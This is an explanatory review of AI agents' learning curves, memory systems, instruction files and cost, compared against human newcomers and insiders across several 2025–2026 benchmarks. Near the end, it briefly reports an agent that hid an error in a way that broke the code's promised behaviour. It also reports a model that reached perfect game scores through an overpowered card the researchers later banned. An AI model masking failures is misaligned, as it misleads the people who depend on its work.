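| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Sonnet 5 learned fastest when nothing changed, but its learning curve lost more than half of its slope when the versions varied, while Opus 5's kept most of its slope. The records of a game about pleasing a series of bosses suggest one reason. By the tenth episode, Opus 5 had learned how the objects on a boss's desk relate to the boss's preferences. It used this to choose the right action, often immediately, and scored 137, the maximum. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch and scored 67 in that episode.

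An agent can also carry over the wrong lesson from earlier episodes. GPT-5 Mini once spent three episodes serving the king the first dish on the menu at every banquet, even though he had refused dishes in that position before and the menu kept changing. Li and colleagues report the comparison between repeated and changing versions only for agents, so it doesn't show whether people's learning curves would have kept more of their slope when the versions changed.

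### Twelve hours on one task

Five or ten episodes are often too few to show where a curve levels off. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, follows agents for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. These include changing large software systems, proving theorems and reconstructing the first detected gravitational wave from raw measurements. An agent can test its work any number of times. It can also submit a version to a separate judge, which scores it on hidden criteria and returns feedback. Each of five models attempted every task, usually three times.

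The learning curve here plots *S*(*t*), the best score an agent has reached after *t* hours. Averaged over all the tasks, it closely follows a formula called a log-sigmoid:

*S*(*t*) = *C* / (1 + (*m*/*t*)^*β*)

*C* is the ceiling that the score approaches, *m* is the time the agent takes to reach half of it, and *β* sets how abruptly the score rises around that time. For example, a hypothetical agent with a ceiling of 60 might reach 30 after one hour. If *β* is 0.8, it scores 22 after half an hour, 38 after two hours and 53 after twelve. If *β* is 2, it scores 12 after half an hour and 48 after two hours.

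This formula is closely related to the power law of practice. The distance left to the ceiling is *C* − *S*(*t*) = *C* / (1 + (*t*/*m*)^*β*). When *β* is 1, this equals *Cm*/(*t* + *m*), which is a power law with exponent 1 and *m* hours of earlier practice. For other values of *β*, the distance falls roughly as *t*^(−*β*) once *t* is much larger than *m*.

The formula accounts for at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average curve, and nearly as much in longer runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks. Curves fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error below one point on a 100-point scale. But three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this one, so the data support an S-shaped average curve more than this particular formula.

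*EdgeBench* offers an explanation in which each task is a network of parts, and solving one part helps with its neighbours. Progress then depends on both how much the agent has already solved and how much is left. If *x* is the solved share, this gives d*x*/d(log *t*) = *βx*(1 − *x*), and the log-sigmoid is the solution. The equation uses the logarithm of time because the explanation assumes that each further step in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching. However, the curves for single tasks are irregular, so the smooth shape may come as much from averaging as from this mechanism.

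A curve of the best score so far can't fall, so it makes progress look steadier than it is. In the gravitational-wave task, an agent based on GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The curve rises from 42.8 to 67.0 but doesn't show the other 197 submissions.

A best score also rises with repeated attempts even if the agent learns nothing. *EdgeBench* tests for this by giving Claude Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks in two ways. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs scored 43.0 on average, compared with 36.1 for the restarts.

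More attempts alone therefore don't explain the higher score, but not all of the 6.9 points come from learning in the usual sense. The continuous agent also kept its half-finished product, which would help even if it had learned nothing, while the restarted agent had to rebuild its product every two hours. Researchers could isolate learning by letting the agent keep its notes but making it start the product again.

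*EdgeBench* also reports that newer models learn faster. On 18 tasks where models had similar first scores, GPT-5.5 (released April 2026) gained about eight times as much over two hours as GPT-5-Codex (released September 2025). Similar first scores don't guarantee similar knowledge, though. A model with more general skill may be better at correcting a poor first attempt.

### People and agents with larger budgets

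*EdgeBench* has no human learning curve to compare with these results. It estimates that an expert would need an average of 57.2 hours per task, but it doesn't report how human scores change over that time. RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of AI research tasks, did compare people and agents at different time budgets, and found that agents did better with small budgets and people did better with large ones.

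METR has since proposed measuring agents by the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement, which is where the two curves cross. It calls this budget the expenditure horizon. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. The agents had expenditure horizons of up to about $3,000, even though METR spent more than $10,000 on the experiment.

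The human line in this comparison is a rough estimate, not a measured curve. The agents' results still show another risk of using best-so-far scores. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries many changes will eventually record a fast time by luck. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both seemed to make progress, but the improvement disappeared when METR retimed the final versions they produced.

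### Repeated play of an unfamiliar board game

Earthborne Rangers is a little-known, mostly card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play its opening section. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), agents played that section 10 or 30 times in a row. They had the rulebook, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat and well below an expert's.

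The agents improved little at basic tactics. Each player starts with 24 cards, and a penalty called fatigue removes cards each round until none are left and the day ends. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue, which allows about 15 rounds a day. A player who moves at random loses 3.5 cards per round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and got fewer than eight rounds. They also tried few kinds of deck, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst.

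Missing knowledge explained part of the gap. When Epoch AI gave the agents an experienced player's written advice, they achieved between 2 and 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives, but remained far below the expert, who achieved 20. A later guide with more specific steps had a larger effect.

Newer models have shown more learning from practice since that report appeared in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page describes a better measure of learning. One set of agents gets eight practice playthroughs and then two that count, while another gets only the two that count. If the practised agents achieve 12 objectives and the unpractised ones 9, the learning score is 3. This measure avoids treating early exploration as poor play. In the July tests, learning scores were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 5 in one setting, and other leading models scored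 between 2 and 3.

A single discovery can have a large effect on an agent's score. GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, which lists one researcher's reports. The best human player had used the same trick. Epoch AI then banned the card because the trick bypasses the tactics Epoch AI wants to measure. The perfect scores don't show whether Astra found the trick through practice or worked it out from the rules at the start.

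For comparison, Epoch AI recruited 15 people from its benchmark creators' personal and professional networks, and 13 stayed in the study. They could play for up to 60 hours in total. Epoch AI now finds that the best models score above the median person on average. Learning is harder to compare, because a person can play the game for the first time only once. Epoch AI measured people's learning as the difference between their last two playthroughs and their first two. People knew the first two would not count, so they might have tried less hard on them, although Epoch AI saw no sign of this in the records.

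Poor note-taking may hide some of what agents could learn. The text of a playthrough soon becomes too long for the context window, so the harness repeatedly replaces it with a summary, and only the summary and the agent's notes remain. An outside audit found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI decided not to make agents tidy their notes, because it considers tidying them part of the ability it is testing. The results therefore apply to agents with an ordinary harness and may understate what the models could learn with a better one.

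### Repeated passes through a benchmark

Developers of agent memory systems often test them by running the same set of tasks several times. *Synergy* (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified. One model's success rate rose from 63.0% to 82.6% and another's from 60.8% to 83.0%. More than 70% of the improvement came in the first five passes, and the curves later flattened, as learning curves usually do. Because the tasks were repeated, the improvement could come from memory of particular repairs.

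*FLEX* (2025) claims a power law between accuracy and the number of stored lessons. Accuracy on the training tasks rose from 81.2% to 94.2% as the store grew from 1,001 to 1,904 lessons. The store less than doubled, and over such a short range a power law, an exponential and a straight line can look alike.

In another test, *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ran agents three times through 165 questions that require research and tool use. The share of questions the agents had answered correctly at least once rose from 56.4% after the first run to 67.9% after the second and 74.6% after the third. Agents without memory answered 52.1% correctly in a single run. If all the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, agents without memory would answer 89% correctly at least once in three runs. The questions differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but it could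 well reach 74.6% without any learning. Li, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline doesn't account for repeated attempts.

A separate test in the same study used 301 other questions and memories that stayed fixed. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy was 52.2% with XferAgent's memory system and 48.2% with no memory. All five competing memory systems did worse than no memory, at 41.9% to 47.5%. Stored experience can therefore reduce performance, perhaps because irrelevant lessons distract the model.

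### Time and cost per repetition

Most of these curves plot scores, while the power law of practice describes the time a person takes on each trial. The closest equivalent for an agent is the time or money it needs to repeat a job.

For an agent without memory, this curve is flat on average. *Good to Go* (2026) gives the example of a routine task that runs every 30 minutes, or 1,440 times a month. Each run incurs the full cost of using the model, even if nothing about the task has changed.

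*GenericAgent* (2026) tracks a system that keeps what it learns, over nine rounds of a workflow.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 9 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 min 30 s | 1 min 38 s | 78% |
| Calls to the model | 32 | 5 | 84% |
| Tokens | 222,203 | 23,010 | 90% |

A power law with no asymptote would have to cut the time by about 38% with each doubling of practice to match the first and last times. But the token counts fell in stages. After the first round, the agent followed a written procedure, and its token use fell from about 66,000 to 36,000 as it shortened the text. It then turned the procedure into a program, and its token use stayed near 23,000 from the sixth round to the ninth. This resembles Anderson's account of people turning facts into procedures, and it is another case of a change in method shaping the curve. However, the test covered only one workflow, and the system's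 own developers ran it.

Memory can make an agent more expensive to run. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves 20 lessons from earlier tasks before each new task. It needed about as many turns as an agent without the lessons (17.6 compared with 16.6). The lessons made the model's input about 20,000 tokens longer on every turn, which raised the cost of running the tasks by 15%. Writing and retrieving the lessons brought the total increase to 40%, from $15.27 to $21.40.

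In the Learn2Play Bench games, memory similarly raised the estimated cost of running Opus 5, from $0.80 per episode without memory to $3.09 with the complete record of earlier episodes in its prompt. Li and colleagues report only averages, which don't show whether later episodes cost less than earlier ones.

A fair cost curve should also include what the agent spends on learning. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) calculates the cost of an episode as

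cost = *p*₁*N*₁ + *p*₂*N*₂ + *p*₃*N*₃

where *N*₁ is the number of new input tokens, *N*₂ the number of input tokens that the provider has recently processed and can reuse, *N*₃ the number of output tokens, and each *p* the price of one token of that kind. The counts include the calls that turn past episodes into reusable skills, spread over the episodes those skills came from.

For the small model GPT-5.4 mini, a million tokens cost $0.75 for new input, $0.075 for reused input and $4.50 for output. An episode with 100,000 new input tokens, 400,000 reused ones and 10,000 output tokens would cost 15 cents. A skill that cost $2 to write and saved 10 cents per use would pay for itself after 20 uses, provided the task didn't change before then.

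## What to expect of an agent that starts without context

Missing context may add little time to one task but a lot over a hundred tasks. In a hypothetical project, an insider needs 1 unit of time for every task and a newcomer needs 10 units for the first. This tenfold ratio is close to the overall gap between contractors and maintainers in METR's repository, but the example's other numbers are made up.

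A newcomer who retains nothing takes 10 units on every task, or 1,000 units over 100 tasks. One who learns by a power law takes 1 + 9*n*^(−0.5) units on task *n*, and one who learns exponentially takes 1 + 9e^(−0.1(*n*−1)). Both learners start at 10 units and approach the insider's time of 1 unit. Over 100 tasks, the values of *n*^(−0.5) add up to about 18.6, so the power-law learner needs 100 + 9 × 18.6, or about 267 units. The corresponding sum for the exponential learner is about 10.5, so that learner needs about 195 units.

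The table varies the learning rate and the number of tasks.

| Worker | 10 tasks | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Exponential learner, rate 0.1 | 70 | 195 | 1,095 |
| Exponential learner, rate 0.02 | 92 | 493 | 1,455 |
| Power-law learner, exponent 0.5 | 55 | 267 | 1,556 |
| Power-law learner, exponent 0.25 | 73 | 474 | 3,127 |
| Permanent newcomer | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

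Over 100 tasks, even the slowest learners here need about half as much time as the permanent newcomer. Over ten tasks, however, the slower exponential learner saves only 8%, so a short trial could easily miss learning that would matter a lot within a year. The shape of the curve also matters over long projects, because the faster exponential learner's extra time never exceeds about 95 units, while the power-law learners' extra time keeps growing, though more and more slowly.

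These units measure time, and an agent's time may cost less than a person's. Kwa and colleagues estimated that more than 80% of agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged for the same task. If each unit of the agent's time costs a tenth as much as the insider's, the permanent newcomer's 1,000 units cost the same as the insider's 100. But this cost comparison leaves out failures. Missing context can lead an agent to a wrong fix rather than a slow one, which somebody then has to notice and correct.

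### Converting a time horizon

METR bases time horizons on how long tasks take newcomers, so they must be converted to compare an agent with an insider. In METR's repository, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. On this estimate, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed about half the time on project work that takes an insider about 7 to 24 minutes (120 minutes divided by 18 and by 5).

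A 50% success rate is a low standard for work that nobody checks. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Requiring 80% success would therefore cut the two-hour horizon to between 20 and 30 minutes of a newcomer's time, or between 1 and 6 minutes of an insider's.

The conversion assumes that an agent's success depends on how long a newcomer would need. Agents' results fit that assumption in METR's own repository but did not fit it well in the open-source projects that METR tested later. The conversion also applies only to work that requires context.

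### A constant factor or a fixed cost

Dividing by a constant factor may also be the wrong calculation. METR's four pairs of times fit a different rule about as well as anyone could ask:

contractor's minutes = 70 + 2 × maintainer's minutes

Contractors may spend about 70 minutes getting to know the code and then work at half the maintainer's speed. They would then need 80 minutes for an issue that takes a maintainer 5 minutes and 110 minutes for one that takes 20. The contractors actually needed 69, 81 and 93 minutes for the three five-minute issues and 113 for the 20-minute issue. If they always took 10 times as long as the maintainer, they would have needed 50 and 200 minutes.

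If so, the slowdown factor would shrink as tasks get longer. The contractor would take 16 times as long as the maintainer on a five-minute issue, about 3 times as long on a one-hour issue, and just over twice as long on a day-long issue. The table shows how much this would change the conversion. The last row is roughly a month of full-time work.

| Horizon in newcomer's time | Insider's time, factor of 18 | Insider's time, factor of 5 | Insider's time, fixed cost plus double |
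|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 7 min | 24 min | 25 min |
| 8 hours | 27 min | 1 h 36 min | 3 h 25 min |
| 167 hours | 9 hours | 33 hours | 83 hours |

Four points can't settle which rule is right, because the maintainers' times take only two values, 5 and 20 minutes, and a straight line can always pass through two averages. The slope depends on a single 20-minute issue, and the contractor's fix for that issue still needed changes. If finishing it had taken another 45 minutes, the rule would be roughly 55 minutes plus five times the maintainer's time.

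The extra time an outsider needs to learn the context is also unlikely to be the same for every task. Seventy minutes may be enough to find the right function, but managers at Microsoft expected newcomers to need months to work independently. A longer task probably touches more of the project and depends on more past decisions. If the time needed to learn these grows in proportion to the length of the task, the ratio of outsider to insider time could stay high. To find out, researchers would have to time insiders and outsiders on several issues at each of several lengths, from a few minutes to a few days.

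The rule also gives different totals for someone who learns and someone who doesn't. Ten five-minute issues would take a maintainer 50 minutes. A contractor would take 170 minutes if they needed the 70 minutes only once, and 800 if they had to start from nothing each time.

### Supplying the context, or letting the agent find it

Samuel Albanie, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a comment on METR's study that if agents fall short of insiders because they lack information, people could give it to them. He took a factor of 10 as a rough measure of what people gain from knowing a codebase, mainly because maintainers already know what contractors must spend time learning during the task. The agents in METR's tests had no access to the chat threads, plans, emails, old terminal sessions and related issues that employees see. Albanie called this unused information a "context overhang".

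Because a model can read far faster than a person, Albanie expected agents with access to this material to gain at least most of what employees gain from onboarding. He predicted that time horizons would rise sharply and then more smoothly, because the most useful sources would help first and the rest would add less.

METR then measured a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, above the long-run trend. This supports the predicted rise but not Albanie's explanation of it, because METR's benchmark tasks need little context. Albanie also acknowledged that METR presumably hires people who are good at this kind of work. If so, context does not account for the whole factor of 10.

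Access to the information may not be enough, either. In the LessWrong discussion of METR's study, another commenter cited research from early 2025 in which models could effectively use much less text than their developers advertised. An agent also can't read what nobody recorded, such as the conventions that newcomers at IBM learned from colleagues.

Kwa and colleagues consider another possibility, that an agent with a long enough horizon could acquire the context on its own. They chose one month, or 167 working hours, as a milestone partly because new hires begin to produce economic value around then. An agent that can complete a month-long task might therefore be able to onboard itself like an employee and then handle work that requires context. In 2025, they extrapolated from the trend that agents would reach a one-month horizon around mid-2029, or perhaps 2027 if the faster growth since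 2024 continued.

The fixed-cost rule shows why this might work. Seventy minutes is more than half of a two-hour task but less than 1% of a 167-hour one, so a long task leaves the agent plenty of time to find out what it needs to know. The measurement is the weak point, because METR would get its one-month figure from self-contained tasks, which never require the agent to find out, for example, which colleague knows why the billing code has an odd exception. One of the study's main authors writes in METR's January 2026 note that a horizon of months is hard to interpret because most human work of that length requires collaboration, which the tasks leave out.

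One month is also a rough figure for how long people take to onboard. Kwa and colleagues cite a range from a few weeks to more than a year. An agent that needed a month's work to learn a project, and then lost all it had learned, would have to repeat that work before making even a five-minute fix.

### Whether agents must learn on the job

*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) argues that AI models lack some basic abilities, and it most stresses continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience on the job. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, had spent more than 100 hours trying to build small tools with these models for his own post-production work. He concluded that large companies were holding back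 because the missing abilities made it hard to get ordinary human-like labour out of the models, not because the companies were stodgy.

Patel is describing what would be a permanent newcomer in the earlier example. A very talented newcomer might take 5 units per task instead of 10, but a less talented person who learned would soon be faster.

*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds an argument from how AI companies spend their money. They were training models in advance to use particular software, such as web browsers and Excel. Patel argues that this training would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job, and that if they couldn't, AGI was not close. But training in advance could make sense even for models that can learn on the job. Firms teach new staff widely used software that the staff could eventually work out themselves, because teaching it once saves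 everyone time.

Patel expected gradual progress rather than a sudden solution. He thought companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, but that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is less sceptical, partly because in his own experience, once he has worked out how to make an AI do something, the problem stays solved. A working set of instructions can serve any number of copies of an agent, whereas a person who has learned a job must spend time training others to pass on what they know. Patel accepts part of this point, having argued in an essay on fully automated firms that people overlook the collective advantages AIs would have.

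The earlier example suggests how large this advantage could be. Suppose ten people each do ten of the 100 tasks, and each learns by a power law with exponent 0.5. Each person needs about 55 units, for a total of 552. Ten copies of an agent with the same learning curve could work in ten rounds and share their notes after each one. Each copy would take 10 units in the first round and 3.7 in the second, when it would have the notes from ten tasks. The total would be 321 units, even though copies working at the same time can't learn from one another.

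This calculation assumes that an agent benefits from a note as much as a person benefits from the experience it records. Agents improved with practice in Learn2Play Bench and *EdgeBench*, but mostly on their own earlier work. Several studies from 2026 tested whether written context helps agents with software projects.

### Tests of instruction files

The instruction file that a harness loads at the start of each session is usually called something like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It typically describes the project's layout, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public repositories have one.

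*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written context files for agents. Each agent attempted every task under three conditions: with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file the agent had generated from the repository. The agents also attempted 300 tasks from popular projects, where only generated files were available.

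The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.21). Generated files lowered it by 2% on the little-known projects and 0.5% on the popular ones, which could also be due to chance. The increase in cost was clearer. Generated files made the average task 20% to 23% more expensive, and the developers' files raised costs by up to 19%.

The agents' records help explain both results. Eight of the 12 developer-written files included an overview of the code, but agents with a file did not reach the relevant parts of the code any sooner. They did follow the files' instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Agents with a file also ran more tests and read more files, which cost more money.

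*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding* (2026) reports a gain in efficiency instead. With an instruction file, the average time per task fell from 163 to 130 seconds, and the model's output became 20% shorter. The two studies used different agents and tasks and measured efficiency differently. An agent can write less and finish sooner in one project but spend more on tests in another.

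Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tried to reconcile such findings by testing two agents on many of the same tasks. Claude Code passed 53% of its attempts without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex passed 59% without and 57% with. When Khatri examined attempts that narrowly failed, the agents seemed to lack skill rather than knowledge of the project. One agent, for example, wrote an entire optimisation step but introduced a bug.

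Missing context could still have contributed to some of these failures. In another task, the project needed to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri classifies this as a poor design choice. An insider who knew how the rest of the project handled tokens might have chosen correctly.

The trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect. With 17 tasks, it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point improvement. Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point improvement would take 120 to 200 tasks.

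One file, which contained a warning that the project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, did seem to save time. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the warning and 2.4 times with it, and its average working time fell from 45 to 34 minutes. The difference comes from five tasks and could be chance, but the warning is a plausible example of what a colleague might tell a newcomer on the first morning. An agent can't easily learn this from reading the code, and learning it by running the suite wastes 20 minutes.

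*The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) criticizes earlier research for treating each file as a single unit, which hides differences between kinds of instruction. Gloaguen and colleagues did remove particular categories from the generated files, and the success rates hardly changed. But those files contained what an agent could already find in the repository, so the best test would use facts that only insiders know.

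These studies also count a task as a success if the code passes tests. METR's reviewers had rejected agents' code for lacking adequate documentation or tests of its own, even though it passed the tests. An instruction file might help most with those failings, and a study that scores only whether the code works would not measure that benefit.

### Tests of saved memory

An agent's memory of earlier work is closer to what a person gains from practice. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of memory with the real histories of software projects. For each main task, the researchers found earlier changes to the same project and labelled them by how much they would help. The agent worked through these changes as tasks, in order, while a memory system stored notes. The researchers then froze the memory and gave the agent the main task three times.

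With free access to the web, the agent solved 93% of 344 tasks without any memory, often by finding the original repair online. When it could no longer look up the repairs, it solved 73%.

Chen and colleagues then focused on 133 tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three runs. In fresh runs without memory, it solved 35.3% of these. With a memory system called A-Mem and notes from 3 to 10 related tasks, it solved 40.4%. With memory, 11.4% of cases changed from failure to success and 6.3% changed from success to failure. When the history also included unrelated tasks, the success rate was 38.1%. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs.

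The new failures mostly happened because the agent reused a remembered solution without checking whether it still applied. People make a similar mistake when a task changes, as Shiffrin and Schneider's participants did when they had to ignore letters they had previously searched for.

Complete records of earlier tasks saved the agent more steps than notes did. It took 185 steps on an average task without memory, 178 with A-Mem's notes and 142 with the complete records of related tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute the saving to details of how the agent had done the work, which compressed notes tend to leave out. But with the complete records, the agent processed between 16 and 33 million input tokens per task, compared with about 6 million with A-Mem.

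The hypothetical power-law learner with an exponent of 0.5 takes 56% less time on the seventh task than on the first. The agent took 23% fewer steps with complete records and 4% fewer with A-Mem. The comparison is loose because the agent's results measure steps rather than time, and its tasks were unusually difficult. The projects are also well known, so the model may have learned a lot about them in training and had less left to learn.

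*VibeMemBench* (2026) comes closer to testing whether agents can share experience. Its developers kept only tasks for which a note about an earlier repair had helped one DeepSeek model, then gave the same notes to five other models. With the notes, four of the five solved more tasks, by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points, and the fifth solved the same number. All four gains were small enough to be due to chance, even though the developers had chosen tasks and notes that favoured memory.

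All five models also took fewer steps with the notes. However, an irrelevant passage of everyday sentences reduced steps too for the three models that received it, so some of the saving did not come from the experience in the notes. For GLM-5, the useful note saved 10.9 steps and the irrelevant passage saved 7.8.

Finding the right note was harder than using it. When four existing memory systems had to write and select the notes themselves, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system did no better than the same model without memory. The project's history contained useful experience, but the memory systems rarely presented it in a useful form.

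Other projects report better results. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) reports that agents resolved more issues when their memory also stored the links between past changes. Two related changes may describe quite different symptoms, so a search for similar wording would miss the connection. In an example from *MemGovern* (2026), an agent first hid an error in a way that broke the code's promised behaviour, but made a proper repair when it had a record of how people had fixed similar problems. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, concludes from such work that the quality of stored experience matters more than the amount.

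More information can make an agent behave less like an insider. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents with different kinds of memory extended a project over several rounds. They solved between 28% and 30% of the tasks in every setting, but the measure of duplicated code was 47% when they remembered only the interfaces of their earlier code and 71% when they had its full source. Agents with the full source tended to rewrite a function instead of calling it. The tests didn't penalise this, but a maintainer would have to maintain two copies of the same function.

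These studies are evidence against the idea that a short file or a store of notes is enough to make an agent an insider. They are weaker evidence against Albanie's full prediction, because the agents didn't have the chats, plans and emails he had in mind. They support Patel's view that current memory falls well short of human learning on the job, although the agent without memory still solved 73% of the tasks in *MemDev-Bench*. Shared notes are easy to copy, but a misleading note can then spread to every copy.

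### Choosing the human comparison

The right human baseline depends on what someone is claiming about the agent. Suppose an agent takes 5 units for every task in the hypothetical project and never learns, while a human newcomer follows the power law with exponent 0.5. The agent takes half as long as the newcomer on the first task, so a company could truthfully advertise it as twice as fast as a human. But the newcomer is faster from the sixth task onwards and has spent less time in total after 14 tasks. The agent also takes five times as long as an insider on every task, so a critic could truthfully call it five times slower than a human.

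For a one-off job that would otherwise go to a contractor, the relevant baseline for the agent is a skilled outsider's first attempt, including the time spent reading and setting up. A later attempt would reflect practice on the job that a newly hired contractor wouldn't have.

For recurring work, it is better to compare total time over the number of tasks one person would actually do, which depends on how long people stay. If each worker in the example left after ten tasks, the average would be 5.5 units per task, and the agent that never learns would be slightly faster. If they stayed for 100 tasks, the average would be 2.7, and the agent would be much slower. At the Dutch call centre, about two-thirds of new workers left the department within a year, so a fully practised worker would be too demanding a baseline for the staff as a whole.

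A claim that an agent could replace a project's maintainer should rest on a comparison with an insider, someone who already knows the project. tuesdaybornwhale argued for using this comparison in forecasts about programming jobs. It should cover the quality of the work as well as the time, including the hours colleagues spend explaining tasks to the agent and checking its answers. METR warned in a January 2026 note that a time horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task, since some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

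Showing that agents learn as fast as people requires a learning curve for each, measured with the same feedback and number of attempts. Comparing an agent's tenth attempt with a person's first would confuse the effect of practice with ability. Both should also start with the same information. If the agent has an instruction file and notes from 50 earlier repairs, a human contractor should get them too, with enough time to read them.
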